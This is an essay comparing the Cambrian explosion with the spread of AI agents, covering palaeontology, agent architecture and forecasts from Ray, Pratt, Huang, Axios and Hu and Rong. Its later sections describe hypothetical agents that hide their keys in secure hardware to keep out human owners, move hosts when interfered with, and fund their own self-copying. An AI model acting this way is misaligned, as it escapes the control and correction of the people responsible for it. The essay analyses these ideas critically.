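# The Cambrian explosion as an analogy for the diversification of AI agents

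## What happened in the Cambrian, and what an AI agent is

The Cambrian explosion is the interval, beginning about 539 million years ago, in which most major animal groups first appear in the fossil record. Since 2023, engineers, investors, journalists and some researchers have used it as an analogy for the spread of AI agents. These are systems that pursue a goal over many steps by choosing actions and using tools, with limited human direction. Some people mean only that there are suddenly many agents. Others mean that there are many kinds of agent, or that agents have begun to evolve through competition and selection, as animals do. The first claim can be true without the others, since a million copies of one program would be many agents of a single kind, with no evolution. Judging these claims requires some palaeontology, some evolutionary theory and an account of how an agent works.

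### The animals and their dates

Geologists put the start of the Cambrian period at about 538.8 million years ago, a figure that dates from 2022 and replaced earlier ones of 542 million (in 2004) and 541 million (in 2012). The length of the explosion is less settled, partly because good radiometric dates exist for only a few regions, and estimates run from about 13 to about 25 million years. *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* (Ruiz-Trillo, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2026) gives 20 to 25 million years. *Low oxygen but dynamic marine redox conditions permitted the Cambrian Radiation* (Alexander, Zhuravlev and colleagues, 2025) dates the event from about 539 to 515 million years ago, a span of 24 million years. Even the longest estimate is less than 5 per cent of the time that has passed since. That is fast only by geological standards, and some palaeontologists dispute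 the word "explosion".

Animals existed before the Cambrian explosion. The preceding period, the Ediacaran, left fossils of soft-bodied organisms, most of them simple and many fixed to the sea floor. Some were frond-shaped and filtered food from the water. Others lay on or moved slowly over mats of microbes, where they fed. Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution* that undoubted animal fossils go back deep into the Ediacaran, whereas bilaterian fossils begin abruptly at or near the Cambrian boundary. Bilaterians are animals with a left and a right side, including insects, snails, most worms and all vertebrates.

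Cambrian seas held animals that swam, burrowed and hunted, and many had shells or armour. Three creatures from the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in British Columbia that preserves soft tissue as well as hard, show the range. *Opabinia* had five eyes and a flexible trunk with a claw at the end. *Wiwaxia* looked something like a slug covered in scales and spines. *Pikaia* was a small, flattened swimmer and an early chordate, the phylum that includes fish and humans. These three lived in the middle Cambrian, somewhat after the main burst. Trilobites, which had jointed legs and mineral armour, appeared earlier. Alexander and colleagues date their first body fossils to 521 million years ago. Very important components of modern animal diversity were in place by about 515 million years ago, according to *Ecological innovations in the Cambrian*.

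### Diversity and disparity

A count of species would miss most of what is odd about this. Biologists distinguish diversity, the number of kinds, from disparity, how much the kinds differ in structure. A tray of twenty beetle species has four times the diversity of a tray holding a beetle, a snail, an earthworm, a starfish and a jellyfish. The second tray has far more disparity, because its five animals come from five phyla, the major groups of animals, each with its own body plan, or basic anatomical layout. Similarly, there are nearly twice as many species of bird as of mammal, but mammals have more disparity, since birds are built much alike while mammals include bats, moles, giraffes and whales.

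Palaeontologists measure disparity by scoring each species on a list of characters and calculating how widely the scores vary. A toy version scores each animal yes or no on five characters: jointed legs, a mineral shell, a segmented body, five-fold symmetry and stinging cells. All twenty beetles get the same scores, so the average difference between two beetles is zero. Two animals from the mixed tray differ, on average, on 2.2 of the five characters. The result depends on which characters are chosen. If they were horn length and wing-case colour instead, the beetles would differ from one another and the jellyfish couldn't be scored. Measuring the disparity of AI agents also requires a list of characters, and a careless choice can determine the result in advance.

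*Wonderful Life* (1989) brought disparity to public attention. In it, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the Burgess Shale recorded an unequalled range of body plans, which later extinctions reduced. Specialists have largely abandoned that view. *At the Origin of Animals* explains that most if not all of the strange Cambrian forms have turned out to be early relatives of living groups, on side branches of the lineages that led to them. Palaeontologists now place *Opabinia*, for instance, near the base of the arthropod tree, below insects and crabs. The part of Gould's account that still holds is that many of the body plans seen in living animals appeared early.

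### Three families of causes

Some explanations of the Cambrian explosion focus on the environment, especially oxygen. Others focus on the genes that control how a body develops, or on ecology, meaning how animals affected one another and the sea floor.

Rising oxygen is a proposed cause of the Cambrian explosion because animals that move, hunt or build skeletons need more energy than those that sit still and filter their food. If oxygen in shallow seas rose past some threshold, these more demanding ways of life would become possible. Alexander and colleagues looked for such a rise on the Siberian Platform, a vast tropical shelf that held over a third of all known skeletal animal groups of the early Cambrian. They analysed rocks from three sites, laid down between about 527 and 519 million years ago, for iron, rhenium and iodine, whose traces in rock depend on how much oxygen the water held.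 In well-oxygenated water, the ratio of iodine to calcium and magnesium in the rock usually exceeds about 2.6 micromoles per mole. The averages at the three sites were 1.47, 1.02 and 0.65, which indicates that the animals there, including trilobites, were living in oxygen-poor water.

Oxygen did rise modestly at intervals, and around those pulses reef-building sponges and trilobites spread into new areas and split into more species. Alexander and colleagues conclude that the radiation did not require high oxygen, and that the pulses let existing groups expand. They also point out that more oxygen provides no definite mechanism by which new groups, or novelties such as segmented bodies, would originate. Some caution is warranted because each rock sample averages over a long stretch of time, later chemical alteration can lower the iodine ratio, and Siberia was one region among several, but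 the separate chemical measures agree. Other researchers have studied the instability of oxygen rather than its amount. *Benthic diel oxygen variability and stress as potential drivers for animal diversification* explores the idea that daily swings in oxygen on the sea floor put animals under physiological stress and so sped up their evolution. None of this recent work attributes the explosion to a simple rise in oxygen alone.

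The genetic explanation concerns regulatory genes, which switch other genes on and off and so lay out a body as it grows. A change in where or when such a gene acts can put an existing structure in a new place, or combine old structures in a new way, without new building material. *Did homeobox gene duplications contribute to the Cambrian explosion?* covers one family of these genes and argues that no combination of environmental changes could have produced the explosion unless the genes for building complex, adaptable bodies already existed.

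But the genes that control animal development seem to be very old. *At the Origin of Animals* reports that many of the key ones appear much deeper in the animal family tree than biologists had expected. Ruiz-Trillo and colleagues find most of the supposedly animal genes even in the single-celled relatives of animals. They cite an estimate that just 25 genes still look unique to animals, and they expect the number to fall. In their account, what was new was how the old parts were controlled, a new "operating system", much as the smartphone combined a camera, a music player and an internet connection that separate industries had already developed.

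Guo and colleagues scored 65 groups of organisms, representing 16 animal phyla, on 2,232 traits and estimated how fast the traits changed along each branch of the family tree. Change in traits tied to development and reproduction sped up earliest, by the middle Ediacaran. That fits the idea that regulatory change had to come before anatomical change. It also suggests that genes were a precondition for the Cambrian burst, but a precondition in place long beforehand cannot explain why the burst came when it did.

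Ecological explanations are meant to explain the timing. The best known is predation. Once some animals ate others, better weapons favoured better defences and vice versa, a cycle biologists call an arms race. Burrowing may also have contributed, because animals that dug into the sea floor broke up the old microbial mats and let oxygen into the sediment, destroying one habitat and creating another. In the data of Guo and colleagues, traits for feeding and movement changed fastest from the latest Ediacaran to the earliest Cambrian, shortly before the great increase in burrowing. They regard such a lag as unavoidable, since animals needed these traits before they could transform the sea floor.

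The ecological explanation most relevant to AI is the "light switch" theory, which is about the evolution of eyes. The zoologist Andrew Parker proposed it in *In the Blink of an Eye* (2003), and *On the Day They Experience* (Hu and Rong, 2025), an essay on AI agents, takes it as a starting point. In the essay's summary, predators became sensitive to light, and prey that had been safe in a dark and featureless world came under pressure to evolve defences, including hard parts. The arms race that followed led to the variety of Cambrian life. The theory would explain why hard parts appeared in many separate lineages at about the same time.

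It is harder to say how well the evidence supports Parker's hypothesis about eyes and armour. Guo and colleagues examined 299 traits of the nervous system, including sense organs, and judged their pattern perhaps the least compatible with the fossil evidence of all the groups of traits they tried. The fastest changes fell on a few short branches, where estimates are least reliable. But they were testing the broader idea of a Cambrian "information revolution" in senses and nervous systems, so Parker's more specific claim could still be right. Timing is also a problem, because trilobites had some of the oldest eyes in the fossil record, and their body fossils first appear about 18 million years after the Cambrian began. Soft-bodied animals may have had eyes earlier and left no trace of them, which would explain the gap but also makes the hypothesis hard to test.

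Many palaeontologists now combine the causes. Ruiz-Trillo and colleagues attribute the radiation to a combination of environmental change, predator-prey arms races and, probably, the reuse of ancient gene networks. *Did homeobox gene duplications contribute to the Cambrian explosion?* relays a more detailed sequence, in which rising seas created shallow habitats, underwater erosion released calcium and phosphate, and animals built the calcium into skeletons. In Alexander and colleagues' account, early animals had the developmental capacity well before the radiation, and later changes in environment and ecology brought it into use. According to *Benthic diel oxygen variability and stress as potential drivers for animal diversification*, no single hypothesis fully explains the timing or is likely to.

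### Natural selection and adaptive radiation

Natural selection drives arms races between animals. It requires that individuals vary, that offspring resemble their parents in the traits that vary, and that individuals with different traits differ in how many offspring they leave. Suppose one beetle in ten has a thick shell, thick-shelled beetles leave 10 per cent more offspring than the others, and every offspring takes after its parent. After fifty generations, about 93 per cent of the beetles have thick shells. If shell thickness came from diet instead and did not pass to the young, the share would stay near one in ten however many thin-shelled beetles predators ate.

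These conditions don't require DNA, or even life, so it is reasonable to ask whether software meets them. They also don't require anyone to plan the outcome. When people choose which variants to keep and copy, as pigeon breeders do, biologists call this artificial selection.

Adaptive radiation is the rapid splitting of a lineage into many forms suited to different niches, or ways of living. The usual example is the finches of the Galápagos Islands, whose common ancestor gave rise to species with beaks for cracking seeds, catching insects or feeding on cactus. A radiation needs open niches to fill, though many biologists also count competition among relatives as a cause of the splitting. The Galápagos species are all recognisably finches, so their radiation raised diversity a good deal but disparity rather little, whereas the Cambrian radiation raised both. Comparing AI agents to Cambrian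 animals is therefore a much stronger claim than comparing them to finches, because it implies a large rise in disparity as well as diversity.

### The parts of an agent

The core of an AI agent is a base model, a trained neural network that takes in text and generates text. It is usually a large language model. The model cannot open a file or run a program by itself, so the agent uses tools, such as web search, file access or a command line. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software that connects the model to its tools. It gives the model instructions, carries out the tool requests in the model's output and keeps this cycle going. Memory is whatever the system stores for later steps or sessions.

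*Frontier Radar #1*, an overview of agents in 2026 from the AI news site The Decoder, describes how these parts fit together in two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The scaffold builds a prompt from general rules, the project's own instructions (stored in a file named CLAUDE.md) and the programmer's request. The model outputs a request to run the test. The scaffold checks that the user's settings allow this, runs the test, adds the error message to the prompt and queries the model again. The model's next outputs may be requests to open a file and then to change a line in it. The loop stops when the model outputs a final answer instead of another tool request.

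Each tool result makes the prompt longer, and a model can take in only so much text at once. On a long job, early decisions can drop out of the prompt, and the agent may contradict them or leave the work half done. A scaffold can summarise the older material, but this loses some detail. The problem is worse between sessions, because each new session starts with no memory of the last. To work around this in Claude Code, an initial agent sets up a progress file and a first saved version of the code. Later sessions read and update these files, so the agent's continuity depends on files stored outside the model.

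An agent's body plan, if the term applies, is the basic arrangement of these parts. The Decoder reports that agents almost always follow the same loop. Their parts are easier to swap than an animal's. A developer can build a new scaffold around an old base model, or put a new base model into an old scaffold, and call either one a new agent, which makes agents hard to count. Companies also use the word loosely. Unlike ordinary automation, which follows a plan somebody wrote beforehand, an agent draws up the plan before carrying it out. The Decoder complains that Microsoft spent months applying the label to what were only prompt templates in its Copilot assistant.

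### The counterparts, and how to test them

Hu and Rong give the most explicit matching of Cambrian features to agent features. Their essay, which they present as speculation, is about agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets and access to social media. The secure hardware they describe is a sealed region of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot inspect or alter. The table's rows from vision downwards come from their essay. The rows for oxygen, regulatory genes and body plans are counterparts the analogy needs to cover the environmental and genetic causes as well.

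| In the Cambrian | Proposed counterpart among AI agents |
|---|---|
| Oxygen | Cheap computing power and capable base models |
| Reusable regulatory genes | Reusable software, such as shared scaffolds and tools |
| Body plan | Basic arrangement of base model, scaffold, tools and memory |
| Vision | Active perception of live data from sensors, online services and social media |
| Shells and other hard parts | Cryptographic keys and secure hardware |
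| Metabolism | Earning money and spending it on computing power |
| Inheritance with variation | Copying of code, with changes through updates or learning |
| Arms race between predator and prey | Attack and defence among rival agents |
| Niches | Domains such as financial analysis, logistics or the control of robots |
| Adaptive radiation | A burst of specialised agents after a new technical or economic opening |

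Philosophers of science have a method for tables like this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the version Mary Hesse developed in the 1960s. One column lists facts about the familiar case, and the other lists their counterparts in the case under study. Known similarities make up the positive analogy, and known differences make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the familiar case for which nobody yet knows whether a counterpart exists, and any prediction has to come from these features. Ruiz-Trillo and colleagues apply the same scheme to animals and smartphones.

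A long list of similarities proves little by itself. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid reasoned that other planets might well have inhabitants, since they too orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities were real but told him almost nothing about life. Hesse therefore required that causes connect the entries within the familiar column, and that there be no compelling reason to deny that causes of the same kind connect the entries in the other column. In the left-hand column, Parker's hypothesis is that eyes made prey easier to find, which made armour useful. The corresponding claim about agents is that access to live data lets some agents exploit others, and that cryptographic keys and secure hardware spread for that reason. An agent that reads live data and holds a cryptographic key fits both rows, but the analogy supports a forecast only if the first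 feature brought about the second.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Hesse's causal requirement may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory. Without knowing the causes, he guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too, and he called for an experiment. An analogy that doesn't meet Hesse's requirement can still be a good reason to investigate. But it weakens with every gap in what people know about either side, and palaeontologists agree much more about which animals appeared in the Cambrian than about why they did.

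## The view that a lifted constraint has opened the way to many kinds of agent

People who compare AI agents with Cambrian animals usually explain both diversifications the same way. They say that useful agents had been possible in outline for some time but lacked a capability, and that since it arrived, developers have been filling open niches by building agents for many tasks nobody had managed to automate. Some palaeontologists make a similar argument about oxygen in the Cambrian explosion, and Parker makes one about eyes. The idea is older than large language models. Scientists, engineers and journalists have forecast or announced a Cambrian explosion of machines at least four times since the early 1990s, and the missing ingredient has changed each time.

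### Thomas Ray's digital organisms

Thomas Ray, an ecologist who had worked in the rainforests of Costa Rica for some 20 years, wanted to produce a rise in diversity and complexity inside computers parallel to the one in the Cambrian explosion (Ray, *Tierra*, 1995). *Virtual Evolution*, a 1994 profile by Slack, describes him as intellectually obsessed with digital diversity. Ray built Tierra, software that simulates a computer on which short programs copy themselves, and wrote the first program by hand. The copying is imperfect, and programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, so Tierra meets the conditions for natural selection.

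Tierra produced parasites and some social behaviour, but its programs stayed small because the best strategy on a single machine was to copy yourself quickly, which a program of 20 to 60 bytes can do. If copying time is proportional to length, a 40-byte program makes ten copies in the time a 400-byte program takes to make one. The longer program would need a large benefit from its extra code to make up for this, and there was no such benefit in Tierra.

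Ray (1995), in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, suggested as a remedy that volunteers run Tierra on thousands of connected computers, using only spare processor time. Because most owners sleep at night, this spare time would shift around the planet every day. Programs that could find and move to idle machines would do better than programs that only copied themselves. But they could not all crowd onto the best machine, so selection would also favour programs that responded to one another. Ray expected these interactions to become the main source of complexity. He compared the result to a rainforest on white sand, where hundreds of thousands of species live on little more than sand, air, water and sunlight, and have adapted mostly to each other.

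This was already an argument that the network would lift a constraint, namely an environment too simple to reward anything complicated. Ray wanted the programs to evolve by natural selection rather than breeding. He pointed out that farmers know how to breed high-yield corn from poor wild corn, but nobody knows how to breed corn from algae. He therefore proposed letting the programs evolve freely, looking for useful ones, domesticating them and removing their ability to reproduce before selling them. He thought the most obvious use would be as "autonomous network agents".

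In 1997 computer scientists, palaeontologists and artists met in Banff, Canada, to discuss parallels between the Cambrian and digital life, according to DigitalSpace's *Digital Digital Burgess Conference Follow-up*. Ray and his colleagues did run Tierra over a network, but the explosion he hoped for did not come. His case that evolving software would be practical depended on sudden bursts of complexity being a general property of evolving systems. His evidence for that was a single burst on Earth, a weakness he partly acknowledged. He also thought the burst might have taken only three million years, far less than current estimates. Autonomous agents did eventually arrive on the network, but they came from companies that trained base models largely on human writing and engineers who wrote the scaffolds.

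### Gill Pratt's argument about robots

Gill Pratt had recently finished running the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest in which the US military's research agency had robots turn valves, climb stairs and drive a car. Pratt (2015), in *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, argued that an explosion in the "diversification and applicability" of robots was on its way. His argument starts with eight technical trends, which Futurism's *Next Wave in Evolution for Robotic Intelligence* goes through one at a time:

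- faster computer chips
- better tools for designing and manufacturing mechanical parts, including 3D printers
- better batteries
- electronics that use less power
- faster wireless communication
- a larger and faster internet
- more data storage
- more computing power worldwide

Robots could benefit from most of these advances without the robotics industry paying for them. For example, makers of phones and other portable devices wanted longer battery life, and robot builders could use the improved batteries. According to Futurism, 13 billion devices are connected to the internet, and the world's computers can carry out about 10²¹ instructions per second.

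A robot with a good battery and a fast chip can still be useless, so the argument also depends on how robots learn. In cloud robotics, a term the roboticist James Kuffner coined in 2010, every robot learns from the experience of all the others. Schmoller (2015) lists the four ideas that Pratt grouped under this heading. The first is memory-based autonomy, in which a robot searches a large store of past experiences for one that matches its situation, instead of following rules a programmer wrote for that case. The others are the rapid sharing of these experiences, learning from imagination (practice in simulation), and learning from people.

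Pratt put most weight on robots' ability to share what they learn. He estimated, in a passage quoted in Kling's *A Robot Cambrian Explosion*, that people communicate at about 10 bits per second and robots at over a gigabit, roughly 100 million times faster. If 10,000 robots each tried to open 100 doors a day and pooled the results, they would record a million attempts daily, which would take one robot about 27 years. A year after Pratt's paper, Google's *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (2016) took up the same idea, on the grounds that a robot relying on its own experience could take far too long to learn a useful range of skills.

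A store of memories doesn't help with a door unlike any the robots have encountered. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large sets of examples, could fill this gap by generalising from those examples. The two technologies would then form what Pratt called a virtuous cycle. Robots at work would supply data that improved the networks, and better networks would make robots worth using in more places, where they would collect more data.

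Pratt based the Cambrian parallel on vision, citing Parker's hypothesis about eyes and noting that cloud computing and deep learning had just made machine vision much better. The parallel fails Hesse's causal test. Parker's predators hunted their prey and pushed them to grow armour, but good vision makes a warehouse robot more useful to the warehouse without starting a similar arms race among robots. Vision might still open new work to robots.

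Pratt considered one serious objection, taken from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Chess programs can beat the best human player but cannot play noughts and crosses. Robots might likewise get better at one narrow task after another without becoming generally useful. In the extract that the blog Afflictor reprints, Pratt replied that chess programs have the rules of chess built in, whereas deep learning uses general methods with little task-specific structure. The same methods had already worked on speech and then on images, and their rapid progress had surprised even experts. He declined to give a date for the explosion.

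### Better robots or more kinds of robot

Soon afterwards a blogger who otherwise admired the paper objected to its title. The Cambrian explosion was mainly an explosion of varieties, and the increase in the number of fossils was secondary, partly because the newer animals had parts that fossilised more easily. The blogger argued that Pratt described technologies that would make existing robots better and more common, which might well be an explosion but lacked the new variety that defined the Cambrian one.

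The best reply is that Pratt's abstract does claim diversification, and that a reason can be given for it. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) explains that a robot's overall size, shape and layout largely determine what it can do. Existing robots range from soft medical devices a few millimetres long to excavators. A body for crawling through pipes or picking fruit is a poor investment if no software can control it outside a laboratory. If learning software became good enough to control almost any body, designers could afford to try many more of them. On this reading, a shortage of competent software had limited the variety of robots, and improvements to existing robots would be the first sign that the shortage was ending.

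This reply shows that Pratt was not simply confusing number with variety. But it depends on designers wanting different bodies, and the virtuous cycle gives them no reason to. Cloud robotics may even discourage variety, because a company that wants its robots to share experience has an incentive to build them alike. A memory of gripping a cup with five fingers is of limited use to a machine with a suction pad. Animals of different phyla could not pool what they had learned, so they had no such reason to stay similar.

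Pratt gave no date, so his forecast can't strictly have failed. About a decade later, when he was running the Toyota Research Institute, its *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up* reported that he saw real progress in humanoid robots because of better AI, but warned that reasoning, a shortage of data and cycles of hype still stood in the way of useful large-scale deployment. Pratt was right that deep learning would matter far beyond speech and images. There is less evidence of an explosion in kinds of robot. Much of the recent excitement is about humanoids, which all share one body plan, and about whether they will work well enough to sell.

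### Jensen Huang's two explosions

The phrase had earlier been posed as a question, but Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, used it as an assertion. In NVIDIA's *AI Is Eating Software*, he wrote in May 2017 that deep learning had created the conditions for a Cambrian explosion of autonomous machines. He pointed to its ability to detect features in raw data. A programmer no longer had to specify what the edge of a road looks like, because the network could learn it from pictures. Huang predicted billions and perhaps trillions of devices running AI, which is a claim about number. He also reported that the number of startups building AI services on the type of chip NVIDIA makes had more than quadrupled in a year, to 1,300.

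At NVIDIA's annual conference in March 2018, Huang spoke instead of an explosion of neural networks. According to BigDATAwire (2018), he traced its start to AlexNet, a network that had made a sudden advance in recognising images in 2012. In its summary of the conference, NVIDIA counted thousands of new models since AlexNet and sorted them into families, including convolutional networks (used mainly for images), recurrent networks (used for sequences such as speech) and generative adversarial networks (in which one network produces fakes and another tries to detect them). It labelled a further group "New Species".

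This second version fits the Cambrian analogy better than the first. Convolutional and recurrent networks differ in how their parts connect, as animals with different body plans do, so Huang was pointing to disparity as well as diversity. He also had a commercial reason to stress this variety. NVIDIA sells general-purpose processors, which customers need if they run many kinds of network and expect new ones. A customer who runs only one kind can buy a chip made just for that. This motive helps explain why a chip company adopted the phrase, though it doesn't make the claim false.

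### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

In spring 2023 two open-source projects, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, quickly made agents built on language models popular with programmers. AutoGPT users typed in a goal, and the program worked towards it by repeatedly calling a model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4, and using tools. BabyAGI kept a list of tasks and had the model add to it and reorder it after each task. Users soon found that the agents repeated themselves, lost track of the goal or ran up charges without finishing.

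These failures are some of the best evidence for the lifted-constraint view. AutoGPT already had the same basic design as the programming agents of 2026. People wanted what it promised, and thousands of developers were ready to build variants, so something else must have been missing. The biological parallel is quite close, because most of the genes for building animals also existed long before the Cambrian burst.

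In February 2026 Axios' *The bot population bomb* announced that the burst of agents had come. It cites three developments that had convinced enthusiasts that agents could now do real work. Gas Town, a project by the programmer and blogger Steve Yegge, assigns dozens of coding agents to roles such as "Mayor" and "Deacons", and has some monitor the others. OpenClaw, first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source assistant that people usually run on their own computers and that calls on larger models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. Moltbook is a discussion forum meant only for bots.

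Most of the evidence in the Axios article is about quantity. Bots' share of web traffic grew rapidly in 2025, and Rohit Krishnan, an investor and engineer, predicted that serious use of agents would soon lead to a trillion of them, or about 125 for every person alive. But the article describes the Cambrian as the time when simple organisms diversified into a vast array of species, and says it is now the chatbots' turn. Its three examples only weakly support the claim that chatbots are diversifying. The agents in Gas Town differ mainly in their roles, OpenClaw is a single scaffold that many people copied, and Moltbook is a place where agents meet.

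Axios also expects that agents will begin copying and improving themselves, and that bots that attack will provoke swarms of bots that defend. Here the article is closer to Ray than to Huang, but Ray took much greater precautions. His organisms could run only on Tierra's simulated machine, and their code was inert data anywhere else. OpenClaw acts on its user's real files and accounts, and security experts quickly warned that it could do serious damage.

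### Which constraint was lifted

A gradual improvement in base models can produce a sudden increase in useful agents. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will finish fewer than one job in 100. At 99 per cent it finishes about 37 in 100, and at 99.9 per cent about 90. An improvement of about five percentage points per step has made a useless agent dependable. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which changes the numbers, but small error rates still greatly reduce the share of long jobs they finish.

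On this view, fixing software, comparing insurance policies and reconciling accounts are different kinds of work, or niches, but they all take many steps, so the same unreliability can block them all. When reliability passes some threshold, many of these niches open at about the same time. Developers can then adapt agents to each one, by adding tools for reading accounts or rules for handling medical records. The argument assumes only that unreliability had blocked many uses and that these uses reward different designs. It doesn't depend on agents reproducing or on the market working like an ecosystem.

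Supporters disagree about which constraint was lifted, and four candidates come up often. The first is tool use. In June 2023 OpenAI gave developers a standard way to have its models output tool requests in a fixed format, so that a scaffold could carry them out without interpreting loose prose. The second is reasoning. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Such a model is more likely to notice that a plan is going wrong.

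Shared tool protocols came soon afterwards. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 as a common format for connecting AI systems to tools and data. With a common format, connecting 10 agents to 100 tools takes 110 adapters, one for each agent and each tool, instead of as many as 1,000 separate pieces of software, one for each pairing. This makes unusual combinations much easier to try, so the protocol is perhaps the candidate with the most direct link to variety, although it doesn't improve the model's decisions.

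The remaining candidate is the ability to work on longer tasks. Gas Town, which appeared at the start of 2026, would make little sense if its coding agents could manage only a few steps before a person had to intervene. But this ability comes partly from the other improvements, and also from better scaffolds, such as those that store progress in files between sessions. The opening summary in a transcript of Huang's March 2026 keynote lists reasoning and agents together among the workloads driving NVIDIA's business, without treating either as the single cause.

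These dates span two and a half years, so "a lifted constraint" is probably too simple. Several constraints eased in turn, and each may have mattered only because the others had eased too. Many palaeontologists now think the same about the causes of the Cambrian explosion. The order of events also doesn't show which change mattered most, but researchers could test this by putting a 2026 base model into the AutoGPT scaffold of 2023, putting a 2023 model into a modern scaffold, and giving both the same long tasks. If the first combination worked and the second did not, the base model had been the main constraint. Palaeontologists can't rerun the Cambrian with less oxygen, so the AI side of the analogy is easier to study in this respect.

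The weaker part of the argument is the step from open niches to many kinds of agent. Axios cautions that breakthroughs in software may not transfer to other fields, because a program is an abstract product and unusually suited to AI. If so, crossing the threshold has opened one large niche and perhaps a few others. Some odd new niches have appeared, including Rentahuman, a marketplace where agents can hire people for physical tasks. Cost is also a limit, because a niche can sustain an agent only if the work is worth more than it costs. Axios calls running swarms of agents expensive and exhausting.

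The improvements that open many niches to AI agents are improvements in generality, so a sufficiently general agent could occupy many niches without changing much. Cambrian animals had less of this flexibility, since a body built for burrowing is usually bad at swimming. An agent that fixes software may need only different instructions and a few new tools to reconcile accounts. Whether lifting the constraint leads to disparity therefore depends on how much a specialised design still gains over a general one.

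### Three claims under one phrase

These sources use the same phrase for claims about number, variety and evolution. The table shows which of these claims each source makes.

| | Number | Variety | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, 1995 | Needed: programs spread over thousands of machines | Yes, his main aim | Yes, by natural selection |
| Pratt, 2015 | Yes: more robots mean faster shared learning | Yes, though his mechanism mainly explains competence | No: robots improve through shared learning |
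| Huang, 2017 | Yes, his main claim | Not argued | No |
| Huang, 2018 | Yes: thousands of models | Yes, in families of network | Only as a figure of speech |
| Axios, 2026 | Yes, with most of the evidence | Implied by the comparison | Expected, once agents copy and improve themselves |

Ray's is the only case in which the variety has to come from programs evolving. In the others, people can create it. Engineers designed Huang's families of networks, and developers write the scaffolds of today's agents, so the lifted-constraint view could be right about variety even if no agent ever reproduces. The number of kinds of agent would then be determined by what developers choose to build and what customers will pay for.

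## The view that agents will become populations that evolve

Some researchers expect developers and customers to lose much of this control. They think agents will earn the money they need to run, copy themselves and compete, so that natural selection determines which kinds exist. Thomas Ray wanted something similar in the 1990s, but his programs could do little except copy themselves, whereas today's agents can do work that people pay for. Researchers who expect this shift disagree about how independent agents must become for it to happen. Hu and Rong describe agents that own themselves, while the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that selection can act on ordinary commercial products.

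### Hu and Rong's light switch

In their 2025 essay, Hu and Rong call most AI systems "blind" because they work from data that people feed them. They compare the first eye to an agent that gathers its own live data, acts on it and observes the result. Payment gives agents a reason to do this, because an agent paid in tokens for timely information earns more if it finds better sources, much as a predator with sharper eyes catches more prey.

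An ordinary programming agent arguably does this already, since it runs a test, reads the error message and tries again. Hu and Rong think an agent must also own its computing power, memory and money before it can have "experience". By this they mean acting as if it had interests of its own, not literal consciousness.

Ownership here depends on cryptography. An agent that holds a private key, a secret number that authorises payments, can control a cryptocurrency wallet. The agent rents a machine on an open marketplace for computing power and keeps its key and code inside that machine's secure hardware. If the host interferes, the agent moves to another machine. The marketplaces and the hardware existed in 2025, but Hu and Rong give no example of an agent that operated this way.

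This part of the essay also departs from Parker's theory, in which eyes came first and armour followed. Hu and Rong make armour a precondition for perception, and its main purpose is to keep out human owners and hosts. The elements of the two cases correspond, but their causal order differs. By Hesse's test, the Cambrian explosion therefore gives little support to this step, though the proposal could still be right for other reasons.

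The next step is metabolism. An agent that can no longer pay for computing stops, and one with a surplus may copy or improve itself. Hu and Rong's main example is Terminal of Truths, a chatbot that asked for a cryptocurrency wallet and received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. It then grew rich from trading a meme token. This is good evidence that a bot can attract money, but Hu and Rong don't report that it took the steps that matter for evolution, which are buying its own computing power and copying itself.

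Hu and Rong had a partial example of arms races in trading bots, which already competed on cryptocurrency exchanges in 2025. An open-source framework called Eliza let developers build bots that remember past trades. Hu and Rong imagine a group of such bots that start out nearly identical. One begins to use satellite images of the weather to predict commodity prices, while another watches for transactions that are about to go through. If the bots could rewrite and copy themselves, which was hypothetical at the time, the more profitable variation would spread.

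Speciation and adaptive radiation among agents had no real examples. Hu and Rong expect lineages to specialise until their code and goals are too different to combine, much as animals of different species usually cannot interbreed. Each new technical or economic opening would then split the lineages further. This isolation is doubtful, because a financial agent with no use for a robot's motor control might use the same memory software, which developers can copy from one to the other.

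Hu and Rong call the Cambrian comparison "ultimately a provocation" and say they are not making a deterministic prophecy. They also describe each phase as grounded in current science and technology. That description is fair for the wallets and the secure hardware, but it overstates the basis for the new species.

### From paying its way to evolving

A simpler argument for the same conclusion doesn't depend on the Cambrian analogy or on blockchains. An agent that earns more than it spends can keep running and use the surplus to pay for a copy of itself. The copies will differ, since a parent can change their instructions or pass on what it has learned. Some will earn more than others and so leave more copies. Variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction are the three conditions for natural selection, so if agents can make a profit and spend it on copies, evolution follows fairly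 easily.

Suppose an agent earns $300 a month from freelance programming, spends $200 a month on computing, and can set up a copy of itself for $500. Its surplus of $100 a month pays for one copy every five months. If the copies do equally well, the population doubles every five months and reaches 64 after two and a half years.

Demand limits this growth. If clients will spend a total of $30,000 a month, 100 agents can earn $300 each, but 150 agents can earn only $200 each. That just covers an agent's costs, so none can save for a copy and the population stops growing.

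Competition is strongest at this point. Suppose one of the 150 agents finds a way to do the same work for $180 a month. It saves $20 a month and can afford a copy of itself after about two years, while the others only break even. As its copies take a share of the work, each agent's earnings fall below $200 a month, and agents of the original kind run out of money. Eventually, without anyone planning it, all the remaining agents are of the cheaper kind, and there are about 166 of them.

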